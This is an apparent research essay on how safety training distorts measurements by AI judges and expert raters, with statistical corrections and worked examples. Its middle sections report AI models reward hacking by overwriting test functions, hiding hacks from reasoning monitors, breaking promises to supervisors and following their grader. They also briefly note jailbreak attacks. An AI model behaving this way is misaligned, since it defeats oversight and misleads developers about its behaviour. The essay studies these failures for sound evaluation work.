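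Disagreement among clinicians also affects the size of a measured improvement. If two clinicians make independent errors at the same rate e, they agree on a fraction 1 − 2e(1 − e) of the answers. Agreement of 74% then implies that each is wrong about 15% of the time. By the same algebra as for an AI judge, a clinician with this error rate has a J of 0.70 and would measure a true drop of 20 points as a drop of 14 points.

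The effect on a relative reduction can be much greater. Suppose 20% of GPT-4o's answers were truly undesired, and the new model cut that share by 89%, to 2.2%. A clinician who mislabeled 15% of undesired answers and 15% of acceptable ones would label 29% of the old answers and 16.5% of the new ones undesired, a reduction of only 43%. The gap between this clinician and a perfect grader would be about as large as the gap between OpenAI's clinicians and its automated graders, and it would come entirely from the clinician's errors.

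The same errors would distort a validation study. Suppose a perfect judge scores two versions, and the share of undesired answers falls from 60% to 10%. When clinicians with independent 15% error rates provide the reference labels, the perfect judge appears to have the following sensitivity:

| Reference | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| One clinician | 89% | 39% |
| Majority of three clinicians | 96% | 63% |

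After training, good answers greatly outnumber bad ones, so most of the answers that a single clinician calls undesired are false alarms. The grader correctly passes these answers, but the study counts them as misses. A developer could mistake these misses for the loss of sensitivity that the study was meant to detect. Before the developer concludes that the grader has become less sensitive, clinicians should reread the answers on which they and the grader disagree, along with some on which they agree.

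The assumption that errors are independent is not very realistic. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the most common disagreement between clinicians was that one saw best practice where another saw a high potential for harm. Differences that large are more likely to come from different standards than from carelessness, and a majority vote would not remove them.

### When the clinicians' standard depends on style

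The clinicians' error rates may also change with the style of the answers. The measured change can then be too large or too small, as with an AI judge.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) shows how this might happen. After a 90-minute training session, three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four models on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each answer. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. They agreed least on whether the model was clear about its limitations.

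One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on this factor because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. If training taught a model to add "I'm an AI, not a professional", the first psychiatrist's ratings would probably rise sharply and the second's might not change, so the measured improvement would depend on who was on the panel.

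Using the same clinicians for both versions controls for how strict each one is in general, but not for this reaction to a phrase that only the new version uses. There is also disagreement about whether the reminder counts as style, since the strict psychiatrist considered it part of a safe answer.

Jafari and colleagues also found that the psychiatrists disagreed more about some models than others, and that they disagreed most about GPT-5's answers when rating clarity about limitations. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than on ADHD, so agreement measured on an easy subject may not carry over to a dangerous one.

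Three psychiatrists are a small group, and individual standards appear to matter less in a much larger dataset. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians and found that the physician's identity explained just 2.4% of the variation in the labels. This may be because narrow yes-or-no criteria leave less room for personal philosophy than five-point scales for qualities such as empathy.

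Physicians still disagreed on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases, mostly for reasons specific to each case. They agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones. Some of this pattern is inevitable because the same labels measured both quality and disagreement, but a weaker version remained after Borgohain and Mariathas corrected for that. Safety training that turns clearly bad answers into borderline ones could therefore make the expert labels less reliable, even if physicians apply the same standard before and after.

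The evidence is mixed on whether longer answers make clinicians disagree more. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians were less consistent in practice ratings of chatbots whose answers were longer and covered more ground, but Borgohain and Mariathas found no clear link between length and disagreement. Missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Showing clinicians the full conversation may therefore reduce disagreement more than asking them to ignore an answer's style.

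### Changing tests and unvalidated graders

OpenAI warns that its taxonomies and measuring tools will change, so future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Such a change came within 16 days, when OpenAI published new scores in its GPT-5.1 card of November 12 for the August and October versions it had already scored in its October addendum.

| Test | October addendum, August → October version | November card, August → October version |
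|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 → 0.926 | 0.251 → 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 → 0.976 | 0.688 → 0.986 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 → 0.933 | 0.893 → 0.893 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 → 0.890 | 0.858 → 0.943 |

The large gain on mental health remained under the new scoring, but the gain on suicidal or self-harm intent disappeared. The August version's failure rate on emotional reliance fell from 49% to 31%, although the model was the same. OpenAI does not explain the differences, which could come from new prompts, new graders or a new sample of answers. Neither self-harm test in the addendum matches the blog post's rise from 77% to 91%, so those figures must come from another test or some combination of tests.

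The tests and live traffic can also show opposite trends. The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored 0.883 on the mental health test, down from 0.944, while early measurements on live traffic showed a slight improvement. OpenAI has low statistical confidence in the live result and notes that the tests focus on situations closer to the worst case.

None of these documents reports how accurate the graders are. OpenAI's October addendum identifies them only as language models and does not give their sensitivity, false positive rate or agreement with clinicians for either version. The November card does not add this information, and the software developer Simon Willison complained that it gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain.

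OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update in May 2026, which taught the model to notice risk that builds up over time. In long conversations, safe answers improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Clinicians advised on the design, but OpenAI does not mention clinicians scoring the answers or anyone validating the graders. The percentages can't be compared with those from October 2025, which describe reductions in bad answers. A rise in safe answers from 60% to 90% would be a 50% improvement by the new measure and a 75% reduction in bad answers by the old one.

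OpenAI does discuss grader accuracy for some of its other tests. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, also from May 2026, OpenAI notes that its gender-stereotype grader's ratings have been consistent with human ratings. It also adjusts HealthBench scores for length, because a longer answer can earn more points without being more useful. A 2,500-character answer loses 2.99 points out of 100 compared with a 2,000-character one. For mental health, OpenAI uses simulated conversations that develop in response to the model's answers, but the card doesn't report a length adjustment or a comparison between the graders and clinicians.

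## When training changes the text that the judge reads

OpenAI used the same taxonomies to teach ChatGPT and to grade it, which could have made the graders less accurate. The risk is greater when the judge's verdict is part of the training reward, because training then favours every answer that the judge passes, including harmful answers that it misses.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

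*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally acted on the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended, such as altering the tests that a program is supposed to pass. Models often write about their shortcuts explicitly in this reasoning, so a judge that reads it can catch many of them.

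The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that happened silently | 11.2% → 36.4% |

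The first two changes are relative to the start of training. Anyone who monitored the model by searching its reasoning for such terms would have concluded that it was cheating much less, although its solutions suggest that it was cheating more.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable Google run with the model's thoughts hidden, hacking-related terms stayed about as common throughout. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although the two runs may have differed in other ways.

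### What the three figures count

The silent share is the fraction of reward hacks that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. So a judge that reads the reasoning and catches exactly the hacks the model mentions would have a sensitivity of 0.888 at the start and 0.636 at the end.

These two numbers can't be used to correct the 61% fall, because that figure refers to terms, not hacks, and so has a different denominator. The model may use several such terms about one hack, or use them while it considers a hack and decides against it. If mentioned hacks had fallen by 61%, the total number of hacks would have fallen to 0.39 × 0.888 / 0.636 = 0.54 of its original level, a reduction of about 45%, but the figures don't show that mentioned hacks fell by that much.

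It probably also has the wrong sign. If hacks rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions did, the number of mentioned hacks fell by only 10%, and the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. (This is a rough calculation too, because a suspicious feature does not prove that a solution is a hack, and one hack can have several such features.)

Hacking terms fell by 61%, but mentioned hacks fell by only 10%. The model may have stopped writing about hacks that it did not carry out, which would explain the difference. The invented counts below fit all three of Google's figures, if we take the 61% to be a fall in the number of tasks where the reasoning contains a hacking term.

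| Per 1,000 tasks | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 178 | 160 |
| Silent hacks | 22 | 92 |
| Hacking terms in the reasoning, but no hack | 233 | 0 |
| All tasks with hacking terms | 411 | 160 |

In this example, a judge that flags every task with a hacking term has a false positive rate of 29% before training and 0% after. The judge also becomes less sensitive. Both changes lower the flag rate, which makes a 26% increase in hacks look like a 61% reduction. A developer who corrected only for the lost sensitivity would still see a large reduction, even though hacks increased.

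Google's result was to be expected from earlier experiments, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. In those experiments, direct training pressure on a model's reasoning led it to hide its intent while it kept cheating. Mowshowitz thinks surprisingly little pressure is enough to cause this.

### How a reward selects for a judge's mistakes

Safety judges usually read the answer rather than the reasoning, but a reward can affect both in much the same way. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a formal framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A much simpler calculation can show how a judge's sensitivity changes.

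Suppose training changes only how often the model gives each of its existing answers. An answer that the judge passes becomes w times as common, relative to an answer that the judge flags. (A common form of reinforcement learning balances reward against staying close to the old model. At its optimum, w = exp(1/β) if a pass earns one point more than a flag, where β is the weight on staying close.) Among harmful answers, the judge catches a share s₀ before training and misses the rest, and training multiplies the missed ones by w. The sensitivity after training is therefore

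s₁ = s₀ / (s₀ + w(1 − s₀))

The false positive rate changes by the same formula, with f in place of s. Both rates fall, although the judge would still give any particular answer the same label as before.

The table starts from the judge and model in the earlier 1,000-prompt example, with a harm rate of 0.20, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10.

| | Before training | w = 10 | w = 100 |
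|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | 20.0% | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| Flag rate | 26.0% | 3.4% | 0.35% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Harmful answers missed, per 1,000 | 20 | 26 | 27 |

At w = 10, this training removes three quarters of the harm. But the flag rate falls by 87%, and the harmful answers that the judge misses become more common. With more training, the flag rate approaches zero while the harm rate levels off at 2.7%, and the judge can no longer detect further progress or further harm.

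Real training could do better or worse than the formula predicts, because the formula leaves out two effects. A model that learns to refuse a whole class of dangerous requests will also refuse some that it used to answer in harmful ways the judge missed. But training can also produce new ways of writing harmful answers that the judge misses, such as a fictional framing, and spread them across many subjects. Which effect is larger probably depends on how varied the training prompts are and how consistent the judge's mistakes are.

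### Models that follow their grader

This kind of selection doesn't require the model to have any notion of a judge. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) provide evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that reinforcement learning can also teach a model to act on what it believes its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that seeks its grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developer's intentions when the grader and developer agree. To make them disagree, the team fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both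 sets described only the preferences, not how an AI model behaves, so neither copy could simply imitate behavior it had read about.

The documents had to describe both parties. In early trials with documents about only one party, models often inferred that the other wanted the same thing.

The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

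| Share of runs with a broken promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, and a second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, on four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents.

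The evidence comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

The study does not measure any judge's accuracy. The grader's preferences were invented, and nobody compared a judge's labels with expert labels at the early and late checkpoints. A reward-seeking model would give harmless answers wherever it expected the judge to recognise harm. The judge would lose sensitivity only if it had blind spots and the model had learned where they were. That seems plausible when the judge supplies the reward over a long training run, but we can't estimate from these experiments how often it happens or how many points it adds to a measured drop.

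Reward-seeking can also make a safety test misleading even when the judge is perfect. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. The harm rate would then be correct for the test prompts but would not apply to ordinary use, and correcting for the judge's errors would not fix this. Højmark and colleagues show a hand-picked transcript in which GPT-5.5 interpreted a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

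### Evidence that training did not reward

A developer can avoid much of the problem by measuring the outcome with evidence that was not used in the reward. In Google's run, the solutions were better evidence than the reasoning, because they could reveal a hack that was not mentioned in the reasoning.

*Steering RL Training* describes an environment where this kind of check is easy. A small model, Qwen3-4B, earned reward for solving programming problems but could cheat by overwriting run_tests(), the function that evaluates its solution. It learned to do so within about 80 to 100 training steps in every observed run, and cheated 79% of the time in the evaluation environment. The program's code shows whether it replaces that function, regardless of what the model writes about it.

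The check remains independent only as long as the developer keeps it out of training. If the developer penalises programs that overwrite run_tests(), the model may learn to solve the problems, or it may learn a different hack that doesn't overwrite the function. The check would show zero cheating in both cases.

A text can also become less informative when it is left out of the reward. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports experiments in toy environments where the penalty applied only to the final output. When the model was penalised for mentioning in the output that it had cheated, it stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too. A developer who scores only final answers therefore can't assume that the reasoning is still an honest record. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes tests for tracking how well a monitor can detect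 misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. Some of these tests are based on properties of the outcome.

When the model acts as an agent, the developer can check which files it changed or which messages it sent. If a user asks for malicious software, the developer can run the resulting program in isolation and see what it does. For many other safety questions, the only evidence is the text that training has changed. For example, whether an answer about a poison or a delusion is harmful depends on what it tells the reader. In these cases, the best available outcome check is an expert who applies the stated definition of harm and whose verdicts were not used in the reward.

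Expert labels are expensive, so developers will still want an AI judge for most answers. This judge should at least be different from the one used in training. The tuning study used the same Opus model for both. The judge should also not be used to filter training examples or choose the final checkpoint. A developer who trains ten variants and keeps the one with the lowest flag rate is also selecting for the judge's mistakes, even if the judge never supplied a reward.

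A second judge may still share the first one's errors. Suppose both judges have a sensitivity of 0.90 before training, so each misses 20 of the 200 harmful answers in the earlier example. Training then uses the first judge's verdicts with w = 10. The second judge's sensitivity after training depends on how many of the 20 answers missed by the first judge it also misses.

| Answers missed by both judges before training | Second judge's sensitivity after training |
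|---|---|
| 2 of 20 (independent errors) | 0.90 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.71 |
| 20 of 20 (identical errors) | 0.47 |

If the two judges' errors are independent, the training does not affect the second judge's sensitivity. If the second judge shares half of the first judge's misses, its sensitivity falls by 19 points, even though it was not used in the training. Judges built on related models or given similar instructions may well share this many misses. Even different judges can share an error, as with Claude 2.1's safe answers, so agreement between the two would not rule out the problem.

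The developer can look for this overlap before training starts. Experts would read a sample of answers that the training judge passed, pick out the harmful ones, and see how many of those the second judge catches. In the middle row of the table, the second judge would catch only half of them, even though its overall sensitivity is 0.90.

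## Two ways to save on expert labels, and what each misses

In the 1,000-prompt example, checking the judge on every answer from both checkpoints would take 2,000 expert verdicts, most of them on plain refusals. Teams commonly reduce this number in one of two ways. Some ask people to read only the answers that the judge flagged. Others measure the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate once, often on an older model, and use the same numbers to correct later scores. Each method depends on conditions that safety training can easily violate.

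### An audit of flagged answers

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published in March 2026, reports 6,642 human labels on answers to harmful requests. (One passage gives 6,442, but the team's own 2,370 labels and the 4,272 from the labelling platform Labelbox add up to 6,642.) The team put 100 requests from HarmBench to four open models, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B, both directly and with four kinds of jailbreak. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, and people labelled only the answers that scored above 0.5. They rated these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted ratings of 3 to 5 as harmful.

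The team skipped the other answers because labelling them would have used up the budget and revealed few disagreements between people and the classifier. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and most attempts end in a refusal or irrelevant text.

False positives are also a serious problem for this kind of attack, because researchers usually count it as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 harmless answers to the same request. An attacker who collects enough answers can therefore seem to succeed against a model that never gives a harmful one.

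The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that answers became less common with each step from level 1 to level 5, which means levels 3 to 5 can't make up more than 60% of the total. StrongREJECT's precision on the labelled answers was therefore about 22%, so nearly four in five of its flags were false alarms. Its precision could be much higher in an ordinary safety test with one answer per prompt.

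The team then tested four other judges (Aegis Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and the larger HarmBench classifier) on 2,746 of the answers. For each combination of model and attack, half of these answers were harmful, so a coin flip would be right 50% of the time. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. On average, the judges were slightly less accurate on the smaller models' answers.

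Moving the judges' thresholds would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, JailJudge gave a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

These results don't show that judges are close to chance in ordinary use, because StrongREJECT had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in the set as harmful, and the set contained few of the plain refusals that most judges classify correctly. The 13-point gap between Llama and Gemma is more relevant to before-and-after comparisons, because the judge and the type of request were the same for both models. But this gap may partly reflect which of each model's answers StrongREJECT flagged.

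### Unanimous judges that were wrong

Agreement between judges might seem like a cheap substitute for expert labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tests this with a score based on entropy. If a share q of the judges flags an answer, the score is

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

With four judges, this score is 1 when they all agree, 0.19 when one dissents and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1, but most of the judges' verdicts contradicted the human labels.

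The judges also tended to fail on the same answers. Three judges that were right on 51% to 59% of answers overall were right on only 17% to 30% of those that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the two rates would have been about the same. A developer who sends only disputed answers to experts would therefore miss many errors, because no expert would check the answers that all the judges get wrong.

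### Correcting for precision

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses its labels to correct attack success rates by multiplying each rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

Applied to a flag rate, this correction removes every false positive. What remains is the share of answers that are harmful and that the judge caught, or s × h in the earlier notation. In the 1,000-prompt example, it gives these results:

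| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| Precision | 69% | 73% |
| Flag rate × precision | 18.0% | 9.0% |
| True harm rate | 20.0% | 15.0% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are harmful | 2.7% | 6.8% |

The corrected rate falls by 50%, but the harm rate falls by only 25%. The uncorrected flag rate falls by 52%, so the developer would have paid for 384 expert labels and reached almost the same wrong conclusion. The corrected rate misses the harm in unflagged answers, which has become two and a half times as common.

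The correction gives the right relative reduction only if the judge's sensitivity is the same at both checkpoints. Dividing both results by the old sensitivity of 0.90 gives 20% and 10%. The 20% is correct for the model before training, but the reduction is still 50%, the same as in the uncorrected results.

The correction works very well when only the false positive rate changes. In the earlier example of hidden progress, the harm rate fell from 20% to 5%, but a rise in false positives kept the flag rate at 23.5%. Precision falls from 69% to 19%, so the corrected rate falls from 18% to 4.5%, a 75% reduction that matches the true one. The method would also reveal the benefit of circuit breakers when a judge flags garbled text. Labelling only flagged answers can uncover a gain that false positives have hidden, but it can't show whether an apparent gain comes from the judge's lost sensitivity.

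### High precision and missed harm

A judge can have high precision and still miss many harmful answers. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with two safety experts on a stratified random sample of 270 answers. The judge's precision was 94.4%. It wrongly flagged about 10 harmless answers but missed 26 harmful ones, which the paper attributes to subtle forms of harm. A reviewer who read only the flagged answers would have found the wrongly flagged ones but none of the harmful answers the judge missed.

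The paper's false negative rate of 9.6%, which it describes as missing one violation in ten, is the 26 missed violations as a share of all 270 answers, not of the harmful ones. The reported precision implies that the judge correctly flagged about 168 harmful answers, so it missed 26 of about 194, or 13%. By the same calculation, it wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless answers, not the stated 3.7%. A developer who put the published rates into a correction formula would get the wrong result.

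Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) compares the model with Gemini 3.7 Flash using automated safety tests. The rate of policy violations fell by 0.4 percentage points for text and rose by 5.4 points across languages. Google DeepMind reviewed flagged content by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious.

That is useful evidence about the apparent decline, but reading flagged answers can only lower the estimate of harm. It can't show whether the small improvement on text came from harm that the judge missed. The card does not describe a similar review of the older model's flagged answers or of answers that passed. If a developer removed false positives only from the new model's score, the 1,000-prompt example would show a drop from 26% to 9%, a 65% reduction. Google DeepMind does not adjust its published scores this way. It also had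 specialist teams search for failures by hand, and they found content safety similar to the older model's or better.

Precision estimates also depend on which answers are sampled. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied how often models make unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists when a follow-up prompt puts pressure on them. Measured against another language model's labels, the automatic scorer's precision after a neutral follow-up was 67% in a sample weighted towards difficult answers and 96% in a sample balanced across models. After a follow-up that appealed to authority, the figures were 63% and 97%. The samples were small, but differences this large could easily distort a correction. If a developer labels the hardest flagged answers from one checkpoint and a random selection from the other, the two precision figures aren't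 comparable.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction with old error rates

Even a judge that doesn't change will have a different precision when harm becomes rarer, because false positives then make up more of its flags. Sensitivity and the false positive rate do not have this problem, so it is tempting to measure them once and reuse them. The Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for disease screening, converts a flag rate p into a harm rate:

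h = (p − f) / (s − f)

Subtracting f removes the flags that the judge would raise if no answer were harmful. Dividing by s − f, which is J, reverses the shrinkage caused by the judge's errors.

Suppose a developer measures s = 0.90 and f = 0.10 on the old checkpoint and uses these values for both the old and new checkpoints. The harm rate before training is (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 20%, which is correct. After training, it appears to be (0.124 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 3%. The developer would report an 85% reduction. The true reduction is 25%, and the uncorrected flag rates gave 52%. With the judge's new error rates, the formula gives the correct harm rate after training, (0.124 − 0.04) / 0.56 = 15%.

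The reused correction does worse than no correction because it divides the artifact by J along with the real change. In the earlier split, the measured drop of 13.6 points consisted of 4.0 points of real change and 9.6 of artifact. Dividing by 0.80 restores the real change to 5.0 points, but it also increases the artifact to 12.0.

The usual confidence interval doesn't reflect this error because it accounts only for sampling error. Suppose experts label 200 random answers from the old checkpoint. If the developer reuses the error rates from those labels for the new checkpoint, the estimated drop is 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 22, well above the true drop of 5. If the experts also label 200 answers from the new checkpoint, and the developer uses each checkpoint's own error rates, the estimate is 5 points, with an interval of about −5 to 15. (Both calculations treat the two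 sets of answers as independent.) The second interval contains the true drop, but it is twice as wide and includes zero, so it doesn't show that training helped.

Crayton ran into the same problem with real data. A more insistent prompt increased unsupported claims by 11.3 points according to the automatic scorer, but by 7.0 points according to the reference labels. Correcting the scores separately for each condition, with 48 labelled answers per condition, gave an estimate of 3.2 points, with an interval of −14.6 to 19.7.

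New expert labels may also be more useful on their own than for correcting the judge. Lee and colleagues compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with a simple average of the expert labels, assuming an unlimited supply of judge labels. Their condition implies that, for a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, the correction is more precise only when the harm rate is between about 17% and 83%. Successful safety training will often bring the harm rate below that range. Reusing error rates is attractive partly because one set of labels can be used for many checkpoints.

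### A shared correction that reversed the result

Fiedler tested the reuse of error rates on MMLU-Pro. The study compares the accuracy of two models rather than the harmfulness of two checkpoints, but the correction works the same way. The judge read a model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the benchmark's answer key.

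Fiedler set aside a third of the questions to measure the judge's error rates. For the shared correction, Fiedler measured these rates only on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers and applied them to both models, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 12B a challenger whose answers had no labels. A developer who reuses an old checkpoint's error rates for a new one does the same.

The table shows the estimated difference on biology questions in points, with 95% intervals. The true difference was +4.8.

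| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| The same, with twice as many labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

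The shared correction roughly doubled Qwen's false lead in the raw scores with one judge and nearly tripled it with the other. Both intervals exclude zero by a wide margin, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the direction of the result.

The size of the error follows from the formula, which divides the raw difference by J when error rates are shared. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers was 0.382, so its corrected difference is −12.7 / 0.382, or about −33. For the other judge, it is −11.5 / 0.528, or about −22. Dividing by J is right if the raw difference is a shrunken version of the true one, but here most of the raw difference arose because the judge was much worse at recognising Gemma's correct answers than Qwen's.

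Fiedler derives the error that reused rates cause in a single model's estimate. In the notation for checkpoints, it is

[(s₁ − s₀)h₁ + (f₁ − f₀)(1 − h₁)] / J₀

The expression in brackets is the artifact with its sign reversed. In the 1,000-prompt example, it is −0.096, and dividing by J₀ (0.80) gives −0.12, so a true harm rate of 15% is estimated as 3%. With the same changes in error rates, a worse judge would produce a larger error. If J₀ were 0.40, the estimate would be 24 points too low, which would put it below zero.

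### The difference in J as a warning

In biology, Fiedler's check on the difference in J would have prevented the mistake. J was lower on Gemma's answers by 0.289 with Mistral Large and by 0.347 with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals excluded zero. In the 1,000-prompt example, J falls from 0.80 to 0.56, so the check would probably work there too with a large enough sample.

It did not work on mathematics questions. The true difference in accuracy between the two models was only +0.3 points, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. Yet the shared correction gave differences of −8.9 and −5.7 points, both with intervals that excluded zero. In engineering, with Mistral Large as the judge, the interval for the difference in J also included zero, but the shared correction gave +20.8 points when the true difference was +1.2.

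The check can miss a problem because changes in sensitivity and specificity can partly offset each other in J. In engineering, Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower on Gemma's answers (0.637) than on Qwen's (0.796), but its sensitivity was slightly higher on Gemma's. A developer should therefore look at the two error rates separately. Doing so would have revealed a difference in engineering, and in mathematics with Mistral Large, but would still have missed the smaller differences in mathematics with Gemma 4 31B.

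The reused correction can fail badly even if J stays the same. Suppose training lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.84 and its false positive rate from 0.10 to 0.04, so J remains 0.80. If the harm rate falls from 20% to 15%, the new flag rate is 16%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimated harm rate of 7.5%. The developer would report a 63% reduction in the harm rate when the true reduction is 25%.

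Finding no difference in a small sample is also weak evidence that none exists. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in false positive rates, when the rates are around 20% to 30%, takes about 292 truly negative answers in each condition. A developer who has labelled that many answers from the new checkpoint no longer needs to reuse the old rates.

### Why prediction-powered inference did better

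In its basic form, prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over many answers and adds the average difference between the expert labels and the judge's labels on a smaller set. Fiedler used a version that adjusts how much the judge's scores count:

estimate = expert average + λ × (judge's average on all other answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. It shrinks towards zero as J does, so a useless judge has no influence and the estimate is the average of the expert labels. When Mistral Large judges Gemma's biology answers, Fiedler's formula gives a λ of about 0.08. The shared Rogan–Gladen correction effectively uses a weight of 1/J instead, which gives a poorer judge more influence. With the J measured on Qwen's answers, that weight was about 2.6.

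This advantage depends on having labelled answers from each model. Fiedler shows that if both models share one set of labels, prediction-powered inference is unbiased only when λ = 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The smaller version of the method used the same total number of expert labels as the shared correction, but split them between the two models. It correctly identified the direction of the difference in biology, and in mathematics its intervals included the true difference for both judges.

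It was still inaccurate in biology, where all four estimates were too high and three of the intervals missed the true +4.8 points. Fiedler advises seriously doubting any estimate when the judge is this poor. λ was near zero for Gemma, so that model's estimate relied almost entirely on the labelled questions, and an unrepresentative selection of them may have pushed all the estimates in the same direction. The intervals also share many labels, so the three misses are not independent.

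### When old error rates can be reused

Lee and colleagues offer the best defence of reusing error rates. They assume that the judge's verdict depends only on an answer's true status, so s and f are the same in the labelled sample and the new test, even if the harm rate differs. In their simulations under these conditions, the Rogan–Gladen correction remained accurate, while the other corrections they tested became biased.

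The table shows three corrections, all calibrated on the old checkpoint of the 1,000-prompt example. In the first case, training lowers the harm rate to 5% and the judge's error rates stay the same. The second case is the original example, in which the judge's error rates change.

| What the developer reuses | Judge unchanged, true harm rate 5% | Judge changed, true harm rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harm among flagged and unflagged answers | 12.0% | 11.0% |
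| Judge's average error | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | 5.0% | 3.0% |

Reusing sensitivity and the false positive rate is the only method that gives the right answer in the first case, but it gives the worst answer in the second. The Rogan–Gladen correction has a theoretical advantage, but that advantage depends on the assumption that safety training is most likely to violate.

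Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that people usually keep the same judge and instructions for both sets of answers. The assumption can still fail for two checkpoints, because training can change a frozen judge's error rates by changing the answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption.

Reuse is most reasonable when training barely changes the features the judge responds to. This may be true of two checkpoints saved close together. It may also be true when a model starts refusing some requests it used to answer in full, provided that it words these refusals like its old ones and the remaining harm is as easy to recognise as before. A judge that relies on a stable fact, such as whether a program replaced its own test function, should also keep about the same error rates. Reuse is hardest to justify when training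 introduces safe-completions, new refusal wording or garbled text.

Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the judge's error rates separately for different kinds of answers, such as short and long ones, and correcting each group on its own. This would help if training only made long answers more common, but not if it introduced a kind of answer that the old checkpoint never gave, such as the partial answers in the earlier safe-completion example.

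### Comparing against a fixed reference

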